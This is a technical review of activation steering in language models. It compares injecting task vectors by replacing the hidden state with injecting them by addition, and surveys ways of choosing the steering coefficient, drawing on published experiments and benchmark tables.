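The second method, Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025), rotates only the part of h that lies in a fixed plane containing the steering vector. It resembles subspace replacement, except that the part in the plane keeps its length. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the fixed plane can keep the method from reaching the desired alignment. Suppose h has length 5, with a component of length 3 in the plane and one of length 4 outside it. Even if the first component points exactly along the steering vector, the cosine between h and the steering vector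 is only 3/5.

Spherical interpolation can reach any cosine, and among all vectors with the chosen length and cosine, it picks the one closest to h. This is the best choice if a change in any direction does equal harm. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some directions matter more, because the model uses them more heavily. Their own method therefore minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where x is the new hidden state and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over hidden states from ordinary text. Changes in directions where hidden states tend to be large then cost more. In practice, this made little difference to general ability. Across four models, average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks was within about 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy with plain spherical interpolation. These experiments steered a model's general behaviour rather than injecting tasks, so they don't show how accurately a model would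 perform a task after a rotation of its hidden state.

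## What direct comparisons of the two operations show

Most published comparisons of replacement and addition also change the vector. The main exception is *ELICIT*, in which Wang and colleagues injected the same full-state vectors both ways and favoured addition.

### The same vector with both operations

The *ELICIT* experiments cover 20 classification and multiple-choice tasks on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, safety and language understanding. The models are Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 2.8B and Mamba 2.8B, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. To extract task vectors, Wang and colleagues ran each model on ten prompts per task, each with 16 random examples and a query, and stored the last token's hidden state after every layer.

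They then injected the vectors at each layer in turn, either replacing the hidden state or adding θ with one of several coefficients. They scored each setting by its accuracy on validation questions and its cross-entropy on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a higher value means worse predictions of ordinary text.

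Adding the vector more strongly raised average accuracy, but it also raised the cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues settled on

h := h + 2θ

which they describe as "consistently" superior across a wide range of tasks, with little damage to language modelling. They report a similar trade-off in the other three models and recommend α = 2 for all of them.

If h and θ are about equally long, the preferred setting puts two thirds of the weight on θ, which is most of the way to replacement. The remaining third, from h, presumably helps because h contains information about the question.

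"Consistently" is a strong word for this evidence. Wang and colleagues present the comparison as graphs, without a table of accuracies for each operation, and describe the effect of strength on average accuracy. An average over 20 tasks can't show that addition did better on each one. α = 2 looks like a compromise between the two measures, since stronger additions were more accurate. The second measure probably puts replacement at a disadvantage, because replacement deletes information that the model needs in ordinary text.

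That damage matters little if someone injects a vector only when the prompt calls for the task. It matters more in *ELICIT*, where a trained classifier chooses the vector for each query and can choose badly. When Wang and colleagues forced the system to inject a mathematics vector for every query, accuracy on language understanding and general knowledge fell significantly.

The paper does report how the complete system, which uses h + 2θ, compares with using no vector. The table shows average accuracy over the 20 tasks, first on bare questions and then on questions with an instruction such as "Answer True or False".

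| Model | Bare, no vector | Bare, vector | Instruction, no vector | Instruction, vector | Instruction, 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2% | 40.9% | 31.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.6% | 36.6% | 28.2% | 43.7% | 53.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.7% | 26.5% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 24.7% |
| Mamba 2.8B | 3.6% | 28.3% | 21.7% | 34.5% | 31.3% |

Compared with using no vector, addition with α = 2 raised accuracy on questions with an instruction in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task group. The exception was general knowledge in Pythia, where accuracy fell from 22.0% to 20.4%. When the prompt already contained 16 examples that a search method had picked for the query, adding the vector helped the two smaller models but lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 53.1% in Llama 3 and from 55.5% to 53.5% in Mistral.

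The table also shows that the vector and the instruction overlap. The instruction added 18 to 22 points without a vector but only 3 to 7 with one. A short instruction therefore supplies much of what the vector contributes on bare questions, which is probably the expected form of the answer.

These prompts should favour addition more than "Corn →" does. With the instruction, they average more than 100 tokens, including a full question and often a list of options. By the middle layers, the last token's hidden state may hold a good deal of information about the question, which replacement would discard. *ELICIT* is decent evidence for adding a full-state vector on tasks like these, but much weaker evidence for adding one on single-word queries.

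### Different vectors for each operation

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with in-context vectors on nine classification tasks, using Llama 2 7B. Both methods were baselines for their own method. For replacement, they chose the best layer for each task on a validation set. For in-context vectors, they tuned the strength by hand on each task and reported the best result. They used five examples per class on every task except DBPedia, and averaged the results with examples or vectors over five random seeds.

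| Task | No vector | Replacement | In-context vector added | Examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | 83.0% | 81.4% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, 5 classes) | 27.0% | 26.0% | 33.5% | 41.7% |
| MR (film reviews) | 73.6% | 82.3% | 84.0% | 93.2% |
| EmoC (emotion) | 41.8% | 44.6% | 49.2% | 75.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 50.0% | 65.7% | 63.8% | 77.3% |
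| AGNews (news topic) | 70.2% | 79.7% | 72.4% | 85.7% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 51.4% | 58.6% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| HateSpeech18 (hate speech) | 54.2% | 67.7% | 60.6% | 70.2% |
| DBPedia (topic, 14 classes) | 72.0% | 89.5% | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Average | 58.1% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 76.4% |

Replacement is 1.7 points ahead of addition on average, but the whole lead comes from DBPedia. Without that task, the two methods tie at about 63.3%. DBPedia is the only task with a single example per class, because more examples would not fit in memory.

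In the other results, the in-context vector scored higher on all four tasks about sentiment or emotion, while replacement scored higher on the five about topic, question type and the like. In-context vectors were designed for changes of tone, and they also did well on sentiment in the experiments by Brumley and colleagues. The split could therefore come entirely from what the vectors represent, rather than from whether they are added to the hidden state or replace it. Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. The two methods differ by 2 points or less on MR, TREC and Subj, while the standard deviation of replacement's scores across seeds was as high as 5.4 points.

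The in-context vector beat the unmodified model on every task, whereas replacement fell slightly below it on SST-2 and SST-5. This difference is weak evidence for addition, because hand-tuning the coefficient nearly guarantees it. A coefficient close to 0 leaves the model almost unchanged, so the best coefficient for a task should hardly ever do worse than the unmodified model.

Replacement recovered 44% of the gain that examples gave over the unmodified model, and the in-context vector recovered 35%. Both figures are far below the share of in-context accuracy that Hendel and colleagues recovered on single-word tasks. Results from single-word prompts such as "Corn →" are thus a poor guide to classification with either operation.

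The experiments on state vectors have a similar mismatch. One of Li and colleagues' baselines replaced the hidden state with a full-state vector, and another added a function vector to it. The function vector did notably badly on some factual tasks, such as naming a person's occupation. Li and colleagues describe it as the average of the ten most effective heads' outputs, whereas Todd and colleagues use the sum. If Li and colleagues divided by ten, they added a vector a tenth as long, equivalent to α = 0.1, and its poor results would be weak evidence about addition. But they may have used a sum of averages and described it loosely.

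*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) informally compares the two operations in a neighbouring field. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states that a researcher injects into it. In Qwen3 8B, every run that replaced a token's embedding with the injected vector did significantly worse than runs that scaled the vector to the hidden state's length and added it after the second layer. The paper suggests that the layer explains the gap, because embeddings have little in common with the hidden states that follow them, so replacement after the second layer might have worked just as well.

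### How tuning changes the winner

Da Silva and colleagues came closer to an even comparison in their survey of up to 36 models. They used the formula βh + αθ from the previous section and searched every layer for both operations. But they always added function vectors (β = 1) and always replaced the hidden state with full-state vectors (β = 0), so the operation and the vector changed together.

They also tuned the two methods by different amounts. For replacement, they chose only the layer. For function vectors, they also tried eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024, and eight coefficients, from 0.5 to 64. In a model with 32 layers, this gave 2,048 settings for function vectors and 32 for replacement. They also reported results for function vectors with default settings, where the coefficient was 1 and they tried only two numbers of heads.

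The score for each combination of a model and one of 11 tasks is the best accuracy over all the settings divided by the accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of combinations whose score reached each level.

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector added, default | Function vector added, tuned | Full-state vector replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
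| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

At every level, replacement beats addition with default settings but loses to tuned addition. Which operation the study favors therefore depends on how much tuning one allows.

The tuned figures are probably somewhat too high. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 50 word pairs per task, and their formula takes the highest score that any setting reached on those pairs. When the true accuracy is 50%, a score on 50 pairs has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance will inflate the best of 2,048 scores more than the best of 32. This bias is unlikely to explain all of the difference between 20% and 52%, but it could account for some of the 17-point lead over replacement at the same level. Software changes also kept Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the replacement tests, so the two methods were tested on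 slightly different sets of models.

The search also changed the kind of vector. For naming capitals in Mistral 7B, the function vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads. In GPT-J, two heads were nearly enough for the same task. A sum over half the heads is much less selective than the vector Todd and colleagues intended, and it contains much more of what the hidden state normally contains.

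Naming an overall winner would also hide large differences between models. Getting many models to translate from English with function vectors was hard, though adding more heads helped. Replacement worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that Da Silva and colleagues tested it on. Post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions, improved average results with function vectors but lowered them with replacement. Someone working with a small instruction-tuned model therefore has some reason to try a function vector first, although these results don't show whether the vector or the operation is responsible for the difference.

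### Gaps between methods that both add

Changing only the vector can produce gaps as large as any in the comparisons above. Brumley and colleagues used addition for both function vectors and in-context vectors, yet the results on capitalisation differed by as much as 71 points.

The methods also differed in where the vectors were injected and how much they were tuned. Brumley and colleagues searched for the best strength and number of examples for each in-context vector but left the function vector at its original strength. In-context vectors did worse on tasks that needed exact answers despite the extra tuning, which makes that result more convincing. The tuning may have contributed to their better results on tasks about style and tone.

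The choice of layer had a sizeable effect of its own. Moving the function vector from layer 11 of 32 to the middle of the model raised average performance on the style tasks by about 10%. One of the results against function vectors is also uncertain. A function vector meant to remove toxicity appeared to lower the share of safe outputs by 27 points, but the standard deviation was 33.1 points, so the drop could easily depend on which examples were used to extract the vector.

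### The conflicting results on GPT-J

The best-known results on the two operations seem to contradict each other. Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state in GPT-J with a full-state vector and recovered most of the model's accuracy on many tasks. Todd and colleagues added an averaged full-state vector in the same model and got only 9.5% accuracy on zero-shot prompts. One could conclude that full-state vectors work with replacement and fail with addition.

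The two experiments differ in at least five ways, some of which are easy to rule out as causes of the low figure. Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, while Hendel and colleagues used the hidden state from one, but averaging generally improves a vector. The averaged vector also encoded the task, since it helped on shuffled prompts. The scoring can't explain the low figure, because leaving out the queries that GPT-J gets wrong with examples would, if anything, raise it. The prompt formats differed too, but each team extracted and injected in its own format.

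The remaining differences are the layer and the operation, including its coefficient. Hendel and colleagues picked the best layer for each task, whereas Todd and colleagues usually injected at a third of the model's depth. The choice of layer probably matters a lot. In the survey by Da Silva and colleagues, replacement often had a high peak accuracy but a low average over layers, so it too would have looked poor at a badly chosen layer. Todd and colleagues also got a better result on antonyms by adding the averaged vector at layer 12, which suggests that the layer matters, although this result covers only one task.

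The coefficient was 1, half the value that *ELICIT* uses successfully with full-state vectors. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also describes averaged hidden states from the arrow as able to induce a task when added to a zero-shot prompt. So the 9.5% does not show that full-state vectors are unsuitable for addition. More likely, the coefficient was too small and the layer was not the best one, but these two papers don't show how much each contributed.

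### Isolating the operation

The table summarises what each comparison changed.

| Comparison | Operation | Vector | Layers and tokens | Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | differs | same | same | several coefficients for addition, none for replacement |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | differs | differs | differ | layer for replacement, strength for addition |
| Da Silva and colleagues | differs | differs | search over all layers for both | number of heads and strength for addition only |
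| Brumley and colleagues | same | differs | differ | strength and number of examples for in-context vectors only |
| Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues | differs | differs | different layers | layer for replacement |

A controlled experiment would use the same vector, layer, token and tuning budget, and change only the operation. The last condition is awkward because replacement has no coefficient to tune. One solution is to give it one, by comparing

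h := αθ with h := h + αθ

over the same list of coefficients. Scaling θ in the first formula barely affects the next sublayer's input, but it does change how far later updates can turn the hidden state, so the extra settings are not wasted. The two arms then differ only in whether the original hidden state stays in the sum.

The experimenter would choose the layer and coefficient for each arm on validation queries, then score both arms on the same separate test queries. Using the same queries makes small differences easier to detect, because only queries that exactly one arm answers correctly affect the difference. If exactly one arm is correct on 10% of n queries, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1/n), which is 4.5 percentage points with 50 queries and 1.4 with 500. Many of the tests described so far used about 50 queries, too few to detect a gap of 3 points.

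This design works only for full-state vectors, since function vectors and difference vectors can't replace a hidden state. For difference vectors, a second comparison would be fair in practice:

h := mean(h_icl) with h := h + mean(h_icl) − mean(h_zs)

Both arms use averages from the same runs. As derived in the previous section, the addition arm differs from the replacement arm only by h − mean(h_zs), which is mostly information about the current query. If addition is useful because it keeps that information, the arms should perform similarly in early layers and diverge in later ones, and the gap should be larger for long questions than for single words. The experiment should therefore include both kinds of query. If the gap is the same at every layer, it probably has another cause.

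None of the studies in the table ran either version. *ELICIT* comes close to the first, missing only a coefficient for replacement and separate accuracies for each operation and task.

Anyone who already has a full-state vector can run a small comparison of the two operations on their own task. One pass over a prompt with examples gives the hidden states for all layers. In a 32-layer model, testing replacement and three addition coefficients at each layer gives 128 settings, and 50 validation queries for each setting means 6,400 short runs. The comparison takes little computation, and because results vary so much between models and tasks, it is a better basis for choosing an operation than any published average.

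## Choosing the coefficient

Both methods require choosing a layer, but addition also requires choosing a coefficient α, and a poor choice can make a good vector look useless. No formula gives the best value for a new vector, so people usually try several and keep one. Knowing how a model's output should change with α helps them decide which values to try and what to measure.

### How α changes the next token

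Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of α exactly for a very simple model. They divide the vocabulary into concepts that don't overlap, such as lowercase and capital letters. Every context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept.

The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the token scores, so it has no layers or normalisation. The analysis also assumes that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The added vector is the difference vector between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it.

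It follows from these definitions that adding the vector with coefficient α changes the probability of token z from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Z(α)

where Z(α) makes the probabilities sum to 1. M(z) is the average log probability of z in the target contexts minus its average in the other contexts, so it is high for tokens typical of the target concept.

As an invented example, suppose the target concept is joy, and the model starts with a 10% chance of producing one of two joyful tokens.

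| α | "happiness" (M = 2) | "laughter" (M = 1) | Everything else (M = 0) | Both joyful tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the model's predictions. Raising α also raises that average, so "laughter" gains probability at first and then loses it to "happiness".

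Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in the simple model, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls, as it does for "laughter". The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest, whose probability keeps falling. Tokens of the target concept peak at a larger α than other tokens. The probability of the whole concept rises in an S-shape, as in the last column. The useful range of α is therefore in the middle, where the concept is likely but the model does not yet put nearly all its probability on one or two tokens.

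They also calculated the damage to the model's predictions in general. For small α, cross-entropy rises by about

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M under the model's own predictions, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small α thus quadruples the damage. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of cross-entropy, where the curve is flat. The concept's probability, on the other hand, does change in proportion to α near zero. A weak addition therefore has some effect at almost no cost, and each further increase costs more than the last.

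### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these results on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. For each of 12 concepts, such as joy, lying and mathematics, they made a difference vector from 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and 500 that did not.

Most of the tokens they tracked rose and then fell, as in the simple model. They saw the same pattern when they added the vector only at the last token, the usual position for a task vector. When they added it in early layers, the tokens that rose were less often related to the concept.

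The S-shape was less reliable. At each α, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. They describe the predicted S-shape as only "partially verified". Harder concepts, such as lying, gave messier curves than joy.

The judge caused some of the irregularity in the results. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose early, dipped and rose again, because the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise instruction to the judge removed most of the early rise.

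Cross-entropy gave the cleanest result, with a U-shape around α = 0 in every model.

### What carries over to task vectors

These experiments used difference vectors for traits and topics, so they don't show whether full-state task vectors would give the same curves. The result on cross-entropy is the most likely to carry over, because it depends on the model already predicting the text well rather than on how the vector was made.

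The results on individual tokens are more doubtful. In the simple model, M(z) doesn't depend on the prompt, so the vector favours the same tokens for every query. The capital-city vector favours different tokens for different queries because of the layers above the injection, which the simple model lacks. At best, the theorems describe how the vector raises the probability of capitals in general.

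With a full-state vector, nothing is subtracted, so M(z) in the simple model becomes the average log probability of z in prompts with examples. Tokens that are common in any text would then score high, along with tokens specific to the task.

As the coefficient α increases, accuracy with a task vector will probably rise and then fall rather than follow an S-shape. A very large α makes the model give the same answer to every query, and that answer is right only by chance.

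In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found such an inverted U for behaviours. They made difference vectors for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, formatting styles and imitations of public figures, and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each answer for the behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

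The rating for the behaviour peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient increased, reaching almost zero at the largest values. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

The two teams measured different things, so this result need not conflict with the S-shape. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any answer with one related word, even if the text made no sense. An answer that just repeats "happiness" would pass, but a judge given a detailed description of joyful behaviour would probably score it lower. Task accuracy is at least as strict as that second judge, so the inverted U is the better guide for task vectors.

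### Relative strength

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, point out that the norm of hidden states varies greatly across layers and model families. A fixed α can therefore be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another.

The length of the added vector matters just as much. Taimeskhanov and colleagues typically used coefficients up to 200 with the original vectors, but went up to 2,000 after scaling the vectors to length 1.

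The relative strength, ρ = α‖θ‖/‖h‖, takes into account the lengths of both the task vector θ and the hidden state h. For example, suppose the separator's hidden state has length 80 and α = 2. A function vector of length 20 then has a relative strength of 2 × 20/80 = 0.5, while a full-state vector of length 80 has a relative strength of 2. For the function vector to have a relative strength of 2, α must be 8. In general, the coefficient that gives a relative strength of ρ is α = ρ‖h‖/‖θ‖.

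Relative strength still doesn't allow a fair comparison between different kinds of vector, because it ignores direction. If the function vector in this example is perpendicular to h, adding it at ρ = 0.5 turns the hidden state by 27°. If the full-state vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with h, adding it at ρ = 2 turns the hidden state by only 25°. A relative strength that works for function vectors may be much too low for full-state vectors.

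Vector length may also explain one of Bas and Novak's results. They found that vectors made from more examples worked best with larger coefficients, which they illustrate with a vegan persona. They attribute this to the greater stability of vectors from larger samples. But they also report that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the sample grew. The same α then adds a shorter vector, so at least part of the increase in the best coefficient may just compensate for the lost length.

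They also found that, across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the steered model expressed the behaviour (correlation −0.05). They conclude that simple statistics of a vector can't be used to choose the coefficient in advance. The test doesn't quite support this, because it compared the separation with the strength of the behaviour and not with the best coefficient. Measuring lengths still helps to find a sensible range, but it won't identify the best value within that range.

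### Fixing α at 1

The easiest procedure is to set α to 1, which needs no data or extra runs. This is a natural choice for a difference vector but harder to justify for a full-state vector, which then gets only about half the weight.

The risk is that a weak result looks like a bad vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, fixed α at 1 when they steered four models to follow formatting instructions that the prompt left out. In three of the models, adding one vector with the same strength at every token of the response did almost nothing:

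| Model | No steering | Vector added at one layer, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 mini | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 13.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 19.0% |

The figures are the percentage of responses that followed the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte had trained these vectors for use at α = 1, so a larger coefficient would not necessarily have helped. With an extracted vector, the right value may be far from 1. Shih and colleagues got almost no effect from function vectors until they scaled them up substantially. A failure at α = 1 is therefore a reason to try other coefficients before giving up on the vector.

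### Sweeping under a limit on damage

A sweep tests a list of coefficients on held-out queries with known answers and keeps the most accurate one. If the model will write more than one word, or might receive the vector on the wrong prompt, the sweep should also reject coefficients that make its ordinary text much worse.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the coefficient in two stages. One first finds the largest coefficient at which the output does not degenerate, for example by becoming the same for every prompt. Among coefficients up to that value, one then chooses the one with the strongest effect that keeps cross-entropy under a fixed limit. They do not test this procedure. *ELICIT* chose α = 2 by similarly weighing accuracy against cross-entropy.

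The quadratic formula can save some runs. If α = 0.5 raises cross-entropy by 0.02, then α = 1 should raise it by about 0.08. With a limit of 0.1, the largest acceptable coefficient is about

0.5 × √(0.1/0.02) ≈ 1.1

This is only an estimate of where to look, because the formula holds only for small α.

Testing eight coefficients on 100 queries at one layer takes 800 short runs, plus a pass over some ordinary text for each coefficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a million tokens for that pass, but a much smaller sample is probably enough to compare coefficients on the same text.

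The measurement should match how the vector will be used. Adding the vector at every token of a web page can do far more damage than adding it once at a separator, so a limit based on the web page could rule out coefficients that are harmless in practice. If the model will write a long answer, measuring the cross-entropy of known good answers after the injection is better.

A common error is to end the sweep when the largest coefficient tested is also the best. The true peak may lie beyond it, so the sweep needs larger values. Another error is to choose the layer using one coefficient and then tune the coefficient only at that layer. The hidden state's length changes with depth, so a layer can score poorly just because the fixed α was too weak there. Sweeping the coefficient at the best three or four layers reduces this risk and takes little extra compute.

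### Searching for a target coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte needed to compare steering methods at the same quality of text, so they searched for the coefficient that gave each method a chosen coherence. Their search uses bisection:

1. Start with a range from 0 to 10 and test the midpoint, α = 5.
2. Have a language model rate the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100.
3. If the average is above the target, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
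4. Stop when the range is narrower than 0.01.

This search takes at most ten steps, while a plain sweep with the same precision would take 1,000. With 20 questions and ten answers to each, ten steps still require generating and rating 2,000 answers. The search needs only questions and a judge, not labelled answers.

Bisection works only if coherence falls steadily as α grows, which fits what Bas and Novak found. The main problem is noise in the ratings. Suppose the target is 80, the true coherence at the midpoint is 81 and the average rating has a standard error of 3 points. The measured average will be below the target about 37% of the time, and the search will then continue in the wrong half and never return to the other. It usually ends near the right value anyway, because such a mistake is likely only when the true coherence is close to the target. Testing a few coefficients around the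 final one, with more answers each, is a quick way to check the result.

A more basic problem is that the search finds the largest coefficient that still produces acceptable text, and the best coefficient may be smaller. If accuracy peaks at α = 2 and coherence reaches the limit at α = 4, bisection returns 4. This matters less for scoring steering methods, which is what Heyman and Vandeputte used the search for. For choosing a coefficient, it is better to treat the result as an upper limit and sweep the values below it.

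The choice of target coherence also matters a lot. With ordinary difference vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B, steered answers scored 74.8 out of 100 for the intended trait when the target was 80, but only 34.8 when the target was the coherence of answers to a prompt that asked for the trait. A claim that steering works at some coefficient therefore means little without a measure of text quality at that coefficient. For tasks with one-word answers, coherence isn't a useful measure, and it is simpler to try a range of coefficients and compare accuracy.

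### Sweeping the relative strength

A sweep over ρ works like a sweep over α, except that the software converts ρ to α using the length of the current hidden state. Xenos and colleagues do this at every token:

h := h + ρ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The tests covered relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Setting the strength relative to ‖h‖ adds almost no computation, since ‖h‖ is available during the run, and it allows the same list of values to make sense in every model.

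The best value still varies between vectors. With plain difference vectors in Llama, the best relative strength for 50 concepts ranged from 0.1 to 1. The paper's own method removes from each vector the directions in which other concepts vary. Its best values were more consistent, between 0.5 and 0.8 for 41 of the 50 concepts. The coefficient may therefore be easier to choose for cleaner vectors, although these experiments steered long answers towards topics and did not test tasks.

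The list of values also has to suit the vector. A range that ends at 1 is reasonable for difference vectors, but it would have excluded the setting *ELICIT* recommends for full-state vectors, which has a relative strength of about 2.

On two of their four benchmarks, personality traits and emotions, Xenos and colleagues also set a limit on damage. They considered only strengths at which the judge rated both fluency and relevance to the prompt above 85 out of 100, then chose the one with the strongest effect. A sweep can therefore limit damage in practice using ratings instead of cross-entropy.

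They were less careful about separating tuning from testing. They cross-validated the other settings of their method but chose the strength by its score on the evaluation prompts. They acknowledge that it is "not itself cross-validated". On one benchmark, each concept had only ten evaluation prompts, so a strength could easily score best by chance. They chose the strength for the other additive methods in the same way, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the scores.

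This error is easy to underestimate. If 11 coefficients all have a true accuracy of 50% and each is tested on a different set of 50 queries, the best will score about 61% on average. Testing them all on the same queries reduces this inflation, because similar coefficients tend to succeed and fail on the same queries, but doesn't remove it. As with the choice of layer, the remedy is a separate set of test queries.

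### Adapting α to the prompt

In the simple model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied, a token's probability peaks at a different α for each context. They take this as a reason to choose the coefficient separately for each prompt. A fixed relative strength already does this partly, because α grows with the length of the hidden state, but it doesn't account for how much of the task that state already represents.

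Heyman and Vandeputte describe an earlier method that does. It adds just enough of the vector for the hidden state to reach a set value along the vector's direction. If v has length 1 and c is the average value of h · v in prompts that already produce the behaviour, then

α = c − h · v

If c = 12, a hidden state with h · v = 2 gets α = 10, and one with h · v = 11 gets α = 1. The method needs only the average c, which comes from the same runs as the vector. In Heyman and Vandeputte's test of formatting instructions, the method reached 19.8% to 39.1%, compared with 10.7% to 19.0% for their trained vector at α = 1. The vectors also differed, so the adaptive coefficient may not explain all of the improvement.

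Their own method learns the coefficient from the hidden state:

h := h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The method learns v, w and b for each behaviour, while α is a single setting for the overall strength. It was developed after measurements showed that an instruction in the prompt changes the hidden states by a large amount at some tokens, such as those that end a sentence, and by close to zero at others. Adding a vector with the same strength at every token doesn't reproduce this pattern.

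Comparing vectors that Heyman and Vandeputte trained with the same objective and added at the same layer isolates the benefit of the learned coefficient. At a coherence of 80, the learned coefficient raised the score for personality traits from 79.3 to 91.1 in Llama 3.2 3B, from 89.0 to 98.8 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 71.6 to 83.3 in Qwen 2.5 7B. On a broader set of 500 concepts, it gave a small gain in Gemma 2 2B (0.311 to 0.367 on a scale of 0 to 2) and none in Gemma 2 9B (0.903 to 0.900).

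This procedure takes more work than the earlier ones. For each personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte generated 1,000 responses to prompts that asked for the trait and discarded the unsuccessful ones. For the set of 500 concepts, they trained on 72 examples per concept. The method can also fit quirks of the training prompts, so the test prompts should differ from the training prompts in wording as well as content.

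An adaptive coefficient may help less with a task vector. Much of the improvement presumably comes from adding the vector at some tokens and not others, but a task vector is usually injected at only one token. The coefficient could then vary only between prompts, so it would help most when the prompts differ widely, for example when some already contain an instruction.

### Learning the coefficients

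When there are many coefficients to set, a sweep becomes impractical. *Implicit In-Context Learning* presents I2CL, a method that finds them by gradient descent. Li, Xu and colleagues run the model on each worked example separately and save two vectors per layer at the last token, the output of the attention sublayer and that of the multilayer perceptron. Averaging over the examples gives ā_ℓ and m̄_ℓ. When the model processes a query, they mix these averages with the outputs that it computes for the query, a_ℓ and m_ℓ:

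h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (λ_a ā_ℓ + β_a a_ℓ) + (λ_m m̄_ℓ + β_m m_ℓ)

Every layer has its own four scalars, so Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, has 128 in all. The same scalars apply at every token of the query. Setting each λ to 0 and each β to 1 restores the unmodified model.

Li, Xu and colleagues start close to that point, with λ = 0.1 and β = 1. They then adjust the scalars to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(y_i | x_i)

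over the N worked examples, where x_i is an example's input and y_i its label. The model's weights stay frozen. The training uses the same examples as the vectors, so it needs no further data, and it takes one to two minutes on a single A100 processor.

During training, they also add random noise to the hidden states so that the scalars don't depend on the states' exact values. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.001‖h‖. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, so the whole noise vector is about 0.001 × √4096 = 6.4% as long as the hidden state.

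The method averaged 75.1% on the nine classification tasks from the previous section. This is close to the 76.4% from putting examples in the prompt, and well above the averages for replacement and for in-context vectors.

I2CL's near tie with examples in the prompt depends on one task, judging whether a sentence is subjective. I2CL scored 73.8% on it, while examples scored 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the other eight tasks, I2CL averaged 75.3% and examples averaged 79.3%.

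Part of the method's success comes from training the scalars rather than from the vectors. When Li, Xu and colleagues extracted the vectors, giving the examples random labels made little difference, but training the scalars on random labels made the method work poorly. The scalars therefore seem to supply much of the information about which label fits which text. The vectors also matter, since replacing them with random noise reduced accuracy to 34.6%.

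In this respect, I2CL resembles light fine-tuning more than injecting a copied vector. LoRA, a standard light fine-tuning method, reached 73.2% with about 4.2 million trained parameters.

### What the I2CL ablations show

Li, Xu and colleagues also compared three ways of combining a saved output v with the model's own output a, using average accuracy over the nine tasks as the measure.

| Formula | Restriction | Accuracy |
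| --- | --- | --- |
| no vector | | 58.1% |
| λv + a | λ > 0 | 63.6% |
| β · (λv + (1 − λ)a) | β > 0 | 71.4% |
| λv + βa | none | 75.1% |

The first formula with a vector can't shrink the model's own output, and it can't subtract the vector, because λ has to be positive. The unrestricted version did learn negative values in some layers. The table doesn't show how much each restriction contributes to the gap of 11.5 points, so the gap alone doesn't show that plain addition is worse.

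The gap between the last two formulas is also odd, because they can express nearly the same combinations. Any pair of weights with a positive sum can be written in either form, and the starting values meet that condition. Some of the 3.7 points probably comes from how easily gradient descent finds good values. The comparison covers learned weights on sublayer outputs in every layer, so it provides little evidence about the best formula for adding one vector at one layer.

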